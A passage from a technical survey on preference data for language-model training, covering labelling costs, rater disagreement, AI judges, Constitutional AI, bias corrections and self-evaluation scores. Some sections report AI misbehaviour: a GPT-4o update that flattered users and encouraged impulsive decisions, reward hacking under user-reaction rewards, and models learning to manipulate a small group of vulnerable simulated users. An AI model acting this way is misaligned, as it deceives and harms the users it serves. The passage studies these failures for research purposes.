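|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | $64,000 | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 82% | $192,000 | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 87% | $320,000 | 0.45 bits |
| 7 | 91% | $448,000 | 0.56 bits |

Seven raters cost seven times as much as one but provide only about three and a half times the information. If more pairs are available, a developer training a reward model usually does better to label new pairs once than to label the same pairs repeatedly. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where an error in a label directly distorts the result.

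The 73% accuracy differs from the 73% rate at which InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another, because two raters can also agree by making the same mistake. If each rater is right with probability p and their errors are independent, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73% then implies an accuracy of 84%, and a majority of three raters would be right 93% of the time. InstructGPT's raters may therefore have been right more often than they agreed.

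All of this depends on raters making independent errors. If they share a preference for long or confident answers, a larger panel will only make the dataset more consistently biased.

### When experts disagree

Hiring experts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote to invented mental-health messages. After practising with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

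The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, all below 0.40, the level under which agreement is conventionally considered poor. Pooling all the factors gave 0.269, so almost three quarters of the variation came from the raters.

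Averaging over more raters improves this figure in a predictable way. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

reliability = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

Jafari and colleagues found that the pooled ratings of three psychiatrists had a reliability of 0.525. Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take nine psychiatrists. At 20 minutes per answer and $100 an hour, having nine psychiatrists rate each of 64,000 answers would cost about $19 million.

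Even then, the average might not represent any psychiatrist's view. When rating whether answers were clear about their own limits, one psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2 because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer recommended professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Both explained their standards coherently in interviews. Disagreement was among the highest on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer can do the most damage.

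Preference pairs would remove some of this disagreement. If one rater always scores answers two points lower than another, both will still choose the same answer from a pair, but the gap lowers their intraclass correlation. But a psychiatrist who scores almost every answer 2 has no preference between most of them on that factor. Three raters are also too few to show how psychiatrists in general would respond.

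### Judgements that express no stable preference

Sometimes a rater has no settled opinion to report. In decades of survey research, people have answered questions they had no view on, or made up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on this research and look for the same behaviour in two datasets of human ratings.

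In PRISM, where people from around the world rate chatbot replies, some raters scored exactly the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no underlying preference and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. The classification is a matter of judgement, and they selected the cases for being inconsistent, so these shares don't measure how common the problem is.

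The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often raters are inconsistent. Its raters score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and some prompts differ only in wording. A rater's two scores for such a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

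Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. This difference is systematic, so a large panel would not average it out as it tends to do with random error.

The consistent raters were not necessarily right. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent, because the scores have little room to differ, and will also raise the average. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, which they call an open question. The 18.6% shows how much a safety dataset can depend on which raters it includes, and a developer who never checks for consistency would miss this.

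Adding more labels doesn't fix this. If raters choose between two greetings at random, a majority vote of seven is as random as a single vote and costs seven times as much. It is cheaper to detect such items early. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to measure consistency. Repeating 5% of the judgements in the $64,000 dataset would add $3,200. Repetition would not catch raters who are each consistent but interpret "helpful" differently from one another. That problem calls for interviews or clearer instructions.

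### Choosing which pairs to label

Most preference datasets use randomly chosen pairs, and the reward model learns little from many of them because it can already predict the choice. Active learning means trying to pick the informative ones. If the current model gives the first output a probability p of winning, a simple measure of what a label would add is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, so by this measure labelling the uncertain pair adds almost three times as much.

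When a reward model gives each of two responses a 0.5 probability of being preferred, it may not have learned what people prefer, or people may be evenly split. A human label helps in the first case but adds little in the second. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) therefore uses a group of reward models and looks for pairs on which they disagree, since models that have all learned that people are split would agree on 0.5. This method needed far fewer queries than random selection to reach the same quality, although another model stood in for the human raters.

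Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, borrow a method from chess. In a Swiss tournament, nobody is eliminated, and each round matches players with similar scores. Their version, Swiss InfoGain, works as follows:

1. Pair the items at random and collect the first comparisons.
2. Update each item's estimated quality from the results.
3. Pair the items again, choosing matches with the highest p(1 − p).
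4. Repeat until no informative matches remain.

In a test on 100 simulated items with known qualities, Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The standard approach, random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model, needed more than 17,500 to produce estimates that correlated more closely with the true values, so Swiss InfoGain saved about 86% of the comparisons. At $1 per comparison, the cost would fall from $17,500 to $2,500.

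The method would probably save less on a real preference dataset. The simulation ranks 100 items against one another, whereas a typical dataset has thousands of prompts with a few answers each, and a rater can only compare answers to the same prompt. Four answers make only six possible pairs, so a tournament can skip few comparisons. The simulated raters also always had an underlying preference, but real raters may have none between closely matched answers, which the method tends to select. The method also needs several rounds, so the developer has to collect and process one batch of judgements before sending out the next set of pairs, whereas random pairs can all go out at once.

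### Sending people only the hard cases

Another way to save money is to have a model label the easy pairs, for a few cents each, and pay people to label the rest. The hard part is finding the pairs the model gets wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) first has a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. People correct the pairs where the reward model contradicts the label or barely prefers one output over the other, because these are the most likely to be mislabelled. The reward model then trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

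On TL;DR and HH-RLHF, this matched the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. For the 64,000 pairs, that would mean about 4,200 human judgements, costing $4,200 with general raters or $139,000 with experts. The saving is probably smaller, because hard pairs take longer to judge and people disagree about them more. If each pair needs three raters, the expert bill rises to about $420,000, a fifth of the original $2.1 million.

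*Hybrid Preferences* (2024) trains a model to predict which pairs would benefit most from a human label. A well-chosen mixture of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. A developer may therefore have reason to use both, even if it can afford to use only human labels.

These methods work only if the model's errors can be detected without human labels. When a model is confidently wrong in the same way on thousands of pairs, for example because it prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the error with no sign that anything is wrong. A small random sample of human labels, including easy pairs, is a useful safeguard.

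### Ratings from ordinary users

Chatbot users already judge the answers they get, so their ratings are nearly free. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, which is the kind of label KTO uses. Users also know what they wanted, while a paid rater has to guess.

Users know less about whether an answer is correct, and they may like being agreed with. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. Its tests had not caught the problem. Standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, though some expert testers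 had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

The user ratings were one of several changes in that update, so the episode doesn't isolate their effect. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) tests this more directly. It trained a reward model to predict when users would give a reply a "Love" reaction, then trained a chatbot partly on that prediction. In a live trial, these reactions rose by 28%, but optimising harder for them led to reward hacking.

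Paid raters also tend to favour replies that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed the choices in HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. A company can reduce this bias in paid raters through instructions and training, but it has little control over why its users press a button.

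Average ratings can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, only some of whom would reward manipulative replies. Even when those users were just 2% of the total, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else.

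## Replacing human raters with AI judges

A language model can compare two answers for a few cents. For summaries and ordinary chat, training on its preferences has worked about as well as training on people's. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers still sample pairs of answers, fit a reward model and train the policy, but an AI judge following written instructions supplies the preference labels. In Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical terms, the judge's probability of preferring one answer to another replaces the human probability. The result depends on how closely the two probabilities match and how training handles the differences.

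### How a judge labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) give the judge a prompt with up to four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and an ending such as "Preferred Summary=", after which the judge's next token should be "1" or "2". They take the judge's probabilities for these two tokens and rescale them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.48 and "2" has 0.12, with the rest on other tokens, the label is 80% for the first answer and 20% for the second.

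The order of the answers can affect the judge's verdict, so the team asks again with the answers swapped and averages the results. If the judge gives answer A 80% when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the final label for A is 65%.

The reward model trains on this percentage. With q as the judge's probability for y₁, the loss is

loss = −q log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))

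The training loss is lowest when the reward gap equals log[q/(1 − q)], where q is the judge's label. For a label of 65%, that gap is 0.62. If the label recorded only the winner, training would keep widening the gap even when the judge had been unsure.

Better prompts helped a little. On pairs of TL;DR summaries, the judge agreed with the human choice 76.1% of the time with a one-line instruction, and 78.0% when it had detailed instructions and explained its reasoning before choosing. Worked examples didn't help on this task, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 73% to 77% of the time, but the comparison favours the judge because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater was confident.

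### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, the first experiment with AI feedback, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness but kept them for helpfulness. They wrote 16 short principles to guide the training of a 52-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic. One principle is to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

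Training had two stages. In the first, a model already trained with RLHF to be helpful replied to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised and rewrote each reply four times, each time in light of a randomly chosen principle. The team fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, this new model wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts of the same kind, and a judge answered a multiple-choice question about which reply better followed a principle. The team trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

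Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than training on its choices alone. When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% trains the reward model toward a gap of 4.6 between the two replies' scores, while a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of only 0.41. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

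Crowd workers then talked with the models and chose between their replies. The paper reports the results as Elo ratings (the scale used in chess) rather than win rates. On harmlessness, the AI-feedback models scored well above models trained on human labels for both qualities. The AI-feedback models also hardly ever gave evasive replies.

The comparison was not quite fair to human feedback. Bai and colleagues told the crowd workers to prefer replies that explained their objections over evasive ones, but the human training labels came from an earlier period, when raters had often rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage of AI feedback may therefore come from the change in instructions. The need for such changes is also an argument for AI judges, since rewriting a principle and rerunning the judge is much quicker than collecting new human labels.

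Over-optimisation still occurred with AI feedback. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### AI and human labels compared

Lee and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They took pairs of answers that people had already labelled, had PaLM 2 Large label them too, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The policies and reward models used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. Human evaluators compared the final policies, and the team also estimated what the win rates would have been with answers of equal length:

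| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Neither kind of label had a significant advantage on these two tasks. On a third task, evaluators rated 88% of the replies from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for SFT. One possible reason is that the raters who supplied the human labels had a different idea of harm from the people who evaluated the final replies.

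The AI labels achieved this with less accurate reward models. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the reward model trained on human labels matched the human choice 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. For helpful replies, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. A reward model's agreement with human choices therefore doesn't fully predict how good the resulting policy will be.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label would cost $0.06 per pair at GPT-4's 2023 prices, less than a tenth of the $0.67 for a human label. Their estimate covers two passes through an 830-token prompt, each with a short explanation. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a similar cost of about $4,000 for 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or $0.04 each. At $0.06, labelling 64,000 pairs costs about $3,800, compared with $64,000 at the $1 assumed earlier for general raters. The $3,800 is also less than the estimated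 $15,000 of computing for the PPO run on summaries, so the labels are no longer the larger expense.

### Judges no larger than the policy

To test whether a large judge was just passing its own ability on to a smaller policy, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, the same size as the policy. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was large, and the difference was not significant. After correcting for length, both figures were 59%.

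This is surprising because the small judge agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time. If we treat the human choices as correct and the errors as random, each label from the small judge carries about 0.05 bits of information and each from the large judge about 0.24. But random errors mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs. They make the reward model's estimates less certain without changing which answer it tends to score higher.

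The team also tried removing the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten scores weighted by the judge's probability for each, rescaled to between −1 and 1. With the small judge, this policy beat the SFT model's summaries 74% of the time and the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Two plausible reasons for the second result are that a reward model reproduces the judge's preferences imperfectly and that it becomes out of date as the policy changes. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time.

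Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went much further down in size. They trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of the human-labelled HH-RLHF dataset using DPO. Its implicit reward then labelled the remaining pairs, and larger models trained on those labels. A separate reward model scored the results:

| Source of labels for OPT-1.3B | Average score |
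|---|---|
| People | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M, trained on human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, trained on human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, given only a prompt | 4.52 |

Labels from the smallest model also matched or slightly beat human labels for training policies of up to 13 billion parameters. When GPT-4 evaluated the results on 100 prompts, the two kinds of label performed about equally well. The judge's size mattered little here, although it strongly affected agreement in the Google experiment. This is probably because Google's judges worked from a prompt, while the small models here had learned the task from human labels.

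The tiny judge agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. Most disagreements were on pairs where the two options were similar in quality, and the separate reward model agreed with the judge in 44.3% of the disagreements. Even a policy trained only on the pairs where the judge and people disagreed scored 4.01, up from about 2.2 for the untrained model.

That last result suggests the experiment is a weak test of the labels. Before DPO, each policy also learned to imitate the answers marked as preferred, and imitating almost any assistant's replies would improve a model that hadn't been trained on such replies. Also, no people judged the final outputs. The experiment gives good reason to try a small trained judge for cheap labelling, but it doesn't show that such a judge labels better than people.

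### Scores and rubrics

Direct RLAIF and GRPO need a score for each answer, which is harder to give reliably than a comparison between two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that single scores can miss subtle differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

Giving an AI judge a finer scale does not necessarily make its judgements finer. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers out of 10, but its scores distinguished only three levels of quality as perceived by people, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. The paper therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

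A judge can also score an answer using a rubric, which is a list of narrow questions. A rubric for a medical answer might ask whether it names the likely cause, mentions a dangerous drug interaction and says when to see a doctor. If the judge finds that an answer meets two of the three criteria, the reward could be 0.67. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a more recent use of AI judges that extends reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Rubrics are more specific than a constitution, which applies the same few principles to every prompt, and more flexible than a program, which can check only answers with a definite form.

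A rubric also makes the standard explicit, so an expert can correct one criterion without relabelling thousands of pairs. But a policy may learn to satisfy the criteria and neglect whatever the rubric leaves out. Other rewards have the same over-optimisation problem, and a longer rubric can reduce it but not remove it.

AI judges are now used in post-training to compare models, supply rewards and filter synthetic training data, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). The paper also surveys newer judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict, instead of only reading the answer.

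### The human judgement that remains

AI judges still depend on human judgement because people write the principles or rubrics, and each of these choices affects every label. Bai and colleagues describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and suggest that a wider group of people should redevelop them.

The judge has usually learned from people too. Tao and Li's judges trained on human preference labels, and in one version of Constitutional AI the judge was itself an RLHF model. The PaLM 2 judges had learned to follow instructions but had no earlier reinforcement learning, so a judge does not strictly need preference training.

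Developers also need human labels to check how good the judge is. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task to compare prompts, then had three people assess each of about 2,000 sets of outputs. At $1 per comparison, having people label 4,000 pairs for checking would cost $4,000, slightly more than having the judge label all 64,000. Human labelling can therefore still make up more than half of the labelling cost, even though people label far fewer pairs.

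### Position, length and style

Unlike random errors, a judge's biases do not cancel out as a dataset grows. Position bias is the easiest to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 Small in 21%, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small in 56%. In these cases the large model nearly always chose the first summary and the two smaller models the second, so a developer can't assume which position a judge will favor.

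Averaging over both orders stops position from deciding the winner, but it also weakens the label. Suppose a judge would assign 73% probability to the better answer if it had no position bias, and its bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. It then assigns the better answer 98% when that answer comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which only slightly favours the better answer. Using both orders also doubles the number of calls to the judge.

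Length is harder to deal with because people favour longer answers too. In the Google experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters with SFT, 161 with human labels and 164 with AI labels. Correcting for length lowered both win rates over SFT by 12 points. The AI judge was no worse than the human raters in this respect, so replacing them with it would not cause the problem or fix it. The correction fits a curve relating the length ratio to the evaluators' choices and estimates the win rate at equal length. This doesn't change the policy itself, and Lee and colleagues suggest that training policies to write answers of similar length would be sounder.

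Judges can also favour text that resembles their own. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, tested what this and the other two biases do to training by building each one into a small judge. They treated labels from a stronger source as correct: a sentiment model for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. One DPO model trained on a mixture of 20% correct labels and 80% biased ones, and another trained on correct labels alone. The correction in the table is described below, and the same stronger source judged the win rates:

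| Built-in bias | Task | Judge's agreement with correct labels | Win rate, mixed labels | Mixed labels with correction | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Longer text | Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Text the judge itself finds likely | Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The biased labels lowered results by 7 to 10 percentage points. Labels with 63% agreement did far more damage here than they had seemed to do with Google's small judge. This fits the idea that systematic errors matter more than random ones, though the experiments differ in many other ways. The biases were deliberate, so the table shows their effect on training, not how strong they are in ordinary judges.

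The most worrying errors are those the judge shares with the policy. If both models have the same misconception, the judge rewards answers that contain it, and training makes the policy more confident in it. Swapping the order of the answers or correcting for length would not reveal this. Using an unrelated judge for evaluation catches part of the problem. In the summary experiment, training on correct labels alone raised the win rate by 32 points when judged by Claude Haiku, which had supplied the labels, but by 28 when judged by a GPT model that had not. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share misconceptions too. For factual errors, a judge that looks up sources or runs code is a better safeguard than a second judge that does neither. Where no such check exists, a sample of human ratings is still needed.

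### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Pooling human and AI labels does not reliably help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. *Hybrid Preferences* found a benefit from mixing them, but it carefully selected which pairs people labeled.

A better use of a small sample of human labels is to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge picks the longer summary in 70% of the pairs it labels. On a smaller set that people have also labelled, the judge picks the longer one 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge's rate is 12 points too high on that set, so a better estimate of how often people would pick the longer summary in the large set is 58%.

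The method that Xia and colleagues call debiased DPO (DB-DPO) applies this idea to the training loss. With ℓ as the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, N pairs labelled only by the judge and n labelled by both the judge and people, it is

DB-DPO loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(judge's label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ℓ(judge's label) − ℓ(human label)]

The first sum runs over the N pairs and the second over the n pairs. The weight w adjusts for differences between the answers in the two sets, which often come from different models.

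In the table above, the correction recovered 55% of the loss from position bias, 29% from length bias and 35% from the judge's preference for its own style. It also reduced the number of correct labels needed. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% correct labels had a win rate of 73.4%, about the same as ordinary DPO with 30% (72.5%). In a pool of 14,764 prompts, that means about 1,500 correct labels instead of 4,400. With only 5%, the gain was 2.4 points with Claude Haiku as judge and 0.4 with the GPT judge, so a very small sample may not help much. The team used another model in place of human raters, who would be noisier.

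The weakness with few human labels is that the estimate of the bias is itself noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove that for methods that remove the bias completely, this noise normally has a floor proportional to 1/n, which no number of extra AI labels can lower. Their own method removes only part of the bias when removing all of it would add too much noise. The best share to remove is

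a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias in the training update, S is the variation in the human labels' effect that the judge's labels cannot predict, and n is the number of human labels in the batch. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, the method should remove 9% of the bias with 10 human labels, 50% with 100 and 91% with 1,000. An accurate judge needs little correction, and a poor one needs almost all of it.

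In practice nobody knows B or S, so the method estimates what it needs from each batch during training. Frankel and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier corrections for reward models, DPO and GRPO when human labels were scarce. Their largest experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

Corrections are also useful when a judge only evaluates a model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for the judge's true and false positive rates in its estimate. For example, if a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and it passes 60% of a model's answers, then only half of the model's answers are good. This corrects the average but doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong.

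### Where AI judges are less reliable

AI labels have matched human ones on tasks that ordinary raters can do well, such as choosing between short summaries or everyday chat replies. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites 2023 results in which GPT-4 agreed with people on open-ended questions more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

The evidence is much less favourable for expert work. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on decisions facing European executives, concludes that human evaluation remains the best way to assess such open-ended tasks. The one frontier model it tried as a judge behaved as the literature on AI judges describes, but a single judge is weak evidence about others. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a policy that amplifies a judge's bias could do serious harm.

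AI labels would also save the most money on expert tasks, since an expert comparison costs about $33 under the earlier assumptions. But the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed so much that their ratings gave no single standard for a judge to match. An AI judge trained on their average ratings would produce consistent labels, which could hide the experts' disagreement.

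## A model's evaluation of its own answers as a quality score

Self-evaluation changes how a model's answers are scored without changing its weights, whereas preference training tries to make better answers more likely. After the model writes an answer, it gets a second prompt with the question of whether that answer is good. The probability it gives to "Yes" replaces the likelihood of the text as the score. This needs no training or human labels. In the test by Ren and colleagues, it worked well for one model on factual questions, but hardly at all for a second model or for summaries.

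### Reducing a text to one token

The likelihood of a long answer depends on its length, wording and topic predictability as well as its quality. A one-word verdict on the answer, such as "Yes", avoids most of these other influences. It is a single token, so its likelihood needs no correction for length, and there are few other ways to word it. Predicting one token is also closer to the pretraining task.

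*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic, tested this on pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where the model only had to answer with a letter, the largest model's probabilities were close to how often each option was right. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the option. The largest model was also well calibrated when asked whether a single option was true or false, although it was overconfident near 0% and 100%.

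The team then applied the true-or-false format to the models' own answers. They gave the model the question and a proposed answer, and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This is probably because a model samples answers to which it already gives a high probability, including the wrong ones. Worked examples helped, but they improved calibration more than the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, though less for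 code and mathematics than for short answers. With these aids, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the average answer, and this gap grew with model size.

### Turning free text into multiple choice

Ren and colleagues adapted both formats to open-ended answers. For each question, they sampled four answers and removed duplicates. In the multiple-choice format, they gave the model all the answers, labeled with letters, and selected the one whose letter had the highest probability. The log-probability of that letter is the answer's score. In the yes-or-no format, they gave the model one answer and asked whether it was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe" or, for a summary, "concise and comprehensive". The score is the probability of "Yes", so it is a version of P(True) with a broader question.

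The multiple-choice format is a natural way to choose among drafts, but its score is hard to compare between questions. One problem is position bias, which also affects AI judges. Ren and colleagues tried to remove it by averaging over all 24 orders of four answers. Accuracy rose by about half a point, but Calibration-AUC, the chance that a good answer outscores a bad one, fell by one to three points, so they kept a single order.

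The model also splits its probability among right answers. If three of the four samples are right, each might get about 30%, while a lone right sample for another question might get 90%. The model answers the first question correctly more often, yet its top answer there has the lower score. This resembles the competition between "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath", except that here the competing answers are all on the list.

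A list can also contain no right answer. The model still has to pick a letter, so the least bad answer can get a high probability. Ren and colleagues therefore add "None of the above" as an option. A high probability for that option suggests that the chosen answer is wrong.

Their hybrid method uses the multiple-choice format to choose an answer and the yes-or-no format to score it. With ŷ as the chosen answer to question x,

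score = p(Yes | x, ŷ) − p(None of the above | x, all the answers)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, so it is not a probability, and 0.67 does not mean a 67% chance of being right.

### The hybrid on one question

Suppose someone asks how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the body. The model's four samples and its invented probabilities in the multiple-choice prompt are:

| Option | Probability |
|---|---|
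| A. Seven years | 0.24 |
| B. A few days | 0.30 |
| C. It passes through within days, like other food | 0.28 |
| D. It never leaves | 0.03 |
| E. None of the above | 0.15 |

Answers B and C are both correct and have a combined probability of 0.58, but B is selected with only 0.30. The method then discards the 0.30 and shows the model only answer B. If the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.82, the final score is 0.82 − 0.15 = 0.67.

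The second question is when a small local museum opened, and the model's four sampled answers are all different wrong years. The model gives the most plausible year a probability of 0.45, "None of the above" 0.40, and the other three years a combined 0.15. When asked about the chosen year alone, it answers "Yes" with probability 0.55. Subtracting the 0.40 for "None of the above" gives a final score of 0.15. Ranking by letter probability would put this wrong year (0.45) above the right answer about gum (0.30), but the hybrid score correctly ranks the gum answer higher.

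### Results on misconceptions and summaries

Ren and colleagues ran the methods on TruthfulQA and on 1,000 TL;DR posts. The table gives Calibration-AUC:

| Score | PaLM-2, TruthfulQA | GPT-3, TruthfulQA | PaLM-2, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 40% | 41% | 50% |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 50% | 42% | 53% |
| Multiple choice | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Multiple choice, "None of the above" | 73% | not run | 50% |
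| Yes or no | 74% | 48% | 52% |
| Yes or no, other samples shown | 69% | 51% | 55% |
| Hybrid | 74% | 52% | 52% |
| Hybrid, "None of the above" | 75% | not run | 52% |

For PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA, the gain is large and clearly comes from the score, because the multiple-choice method and the plain hybrid choose the same answers. The hybrid's score separates right from wrong 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the multiple-choice method's letter probability. The more elaborate parts of the method add little, since a single yes-or-no question reaches 74% by itself. With 817 questions, each of these figures has a standard error of nearly two points.

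The "none of the above" option raised the multiple-choice score by 19 points. In the Anthropic results, replacing an option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and damaged calibration, because the model chose it too rarely. These findings are compatible because ranking requires only that the option gets more probability when the answers are wrong, even if it always gets too little.

These results did not hold for GPT-3, whose best score, 52%, is indistinguishable from chance. OpenAI's API returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the team could not test the "None of the above" versions. But the team did test the plain hybrid on both models, and it scored 22 points lower on GPT-3.

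The multiple-choice format still helped GPT-3 choose among its drafts, raising accuracy from 67% when picking the answer with the highest likelihood to 72% when picking by letter. A model can therefore be useful for comparing answers to the same question even when its scores don't show which questions it got right. PaLM-2's accuracy rose from 53% with length-normalised likelihood to 58–59% with the self-evaluation methods. Having PaLM-2 criticise and rewrite its answers first raised the hybrid's accuracy from 58% to 65%, but lowered its Calibration-AUC from 75% to 73%.

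On summaries, where quality is a matter of judgement, the gain almost disappeared. The hybrid scored 52%, slightly below length-normalised likelihood, and the best variant scored 55%. The standard errors, about two points, are too large to establish that any of these scores is better than another. The share of chosen summaries that counted as good rose only from 69.4% to at most 70.8%.

The reward model that supplied the labels may be part of the problem. It was trained on comparisons between summaries of the same post, so it may not be reliable for comparing summaries of different posts, as Calibration-AUC does. The task is also harder than the one Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 Large, which only had to compare two summaries of one post.

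Both sets of labels also depend on human feedback. The TruthfulQA grader was a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human judgements, and its labels match those judgements 90% to 95% of the time. Self-evaluation produced its scores without human labels, but Ren and colleagues needed models trained on human labels to test those scores. They also made no comparison before and after preference training, so their results cannot show whether self-evaluation works as well as that training.

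### The extra inference

A model's likelihood is available as soon as it has written an answer. According to Ren and colleagues, self-evaluation takes one more inference pass, or two for the hybrid. These passes are short, since the model processes the text in parallel and produces one token. Sampling several answers takes more computation. Four answers of 100 tokens take 400 generation steps, and the hybrid's two verdicts add only two. A developer deciding whether to show an answer can sample it once and ask one yes-or-no question, which for PaLM-2 on TruthfulQA would probably keep most of the gain in ranking.

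### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

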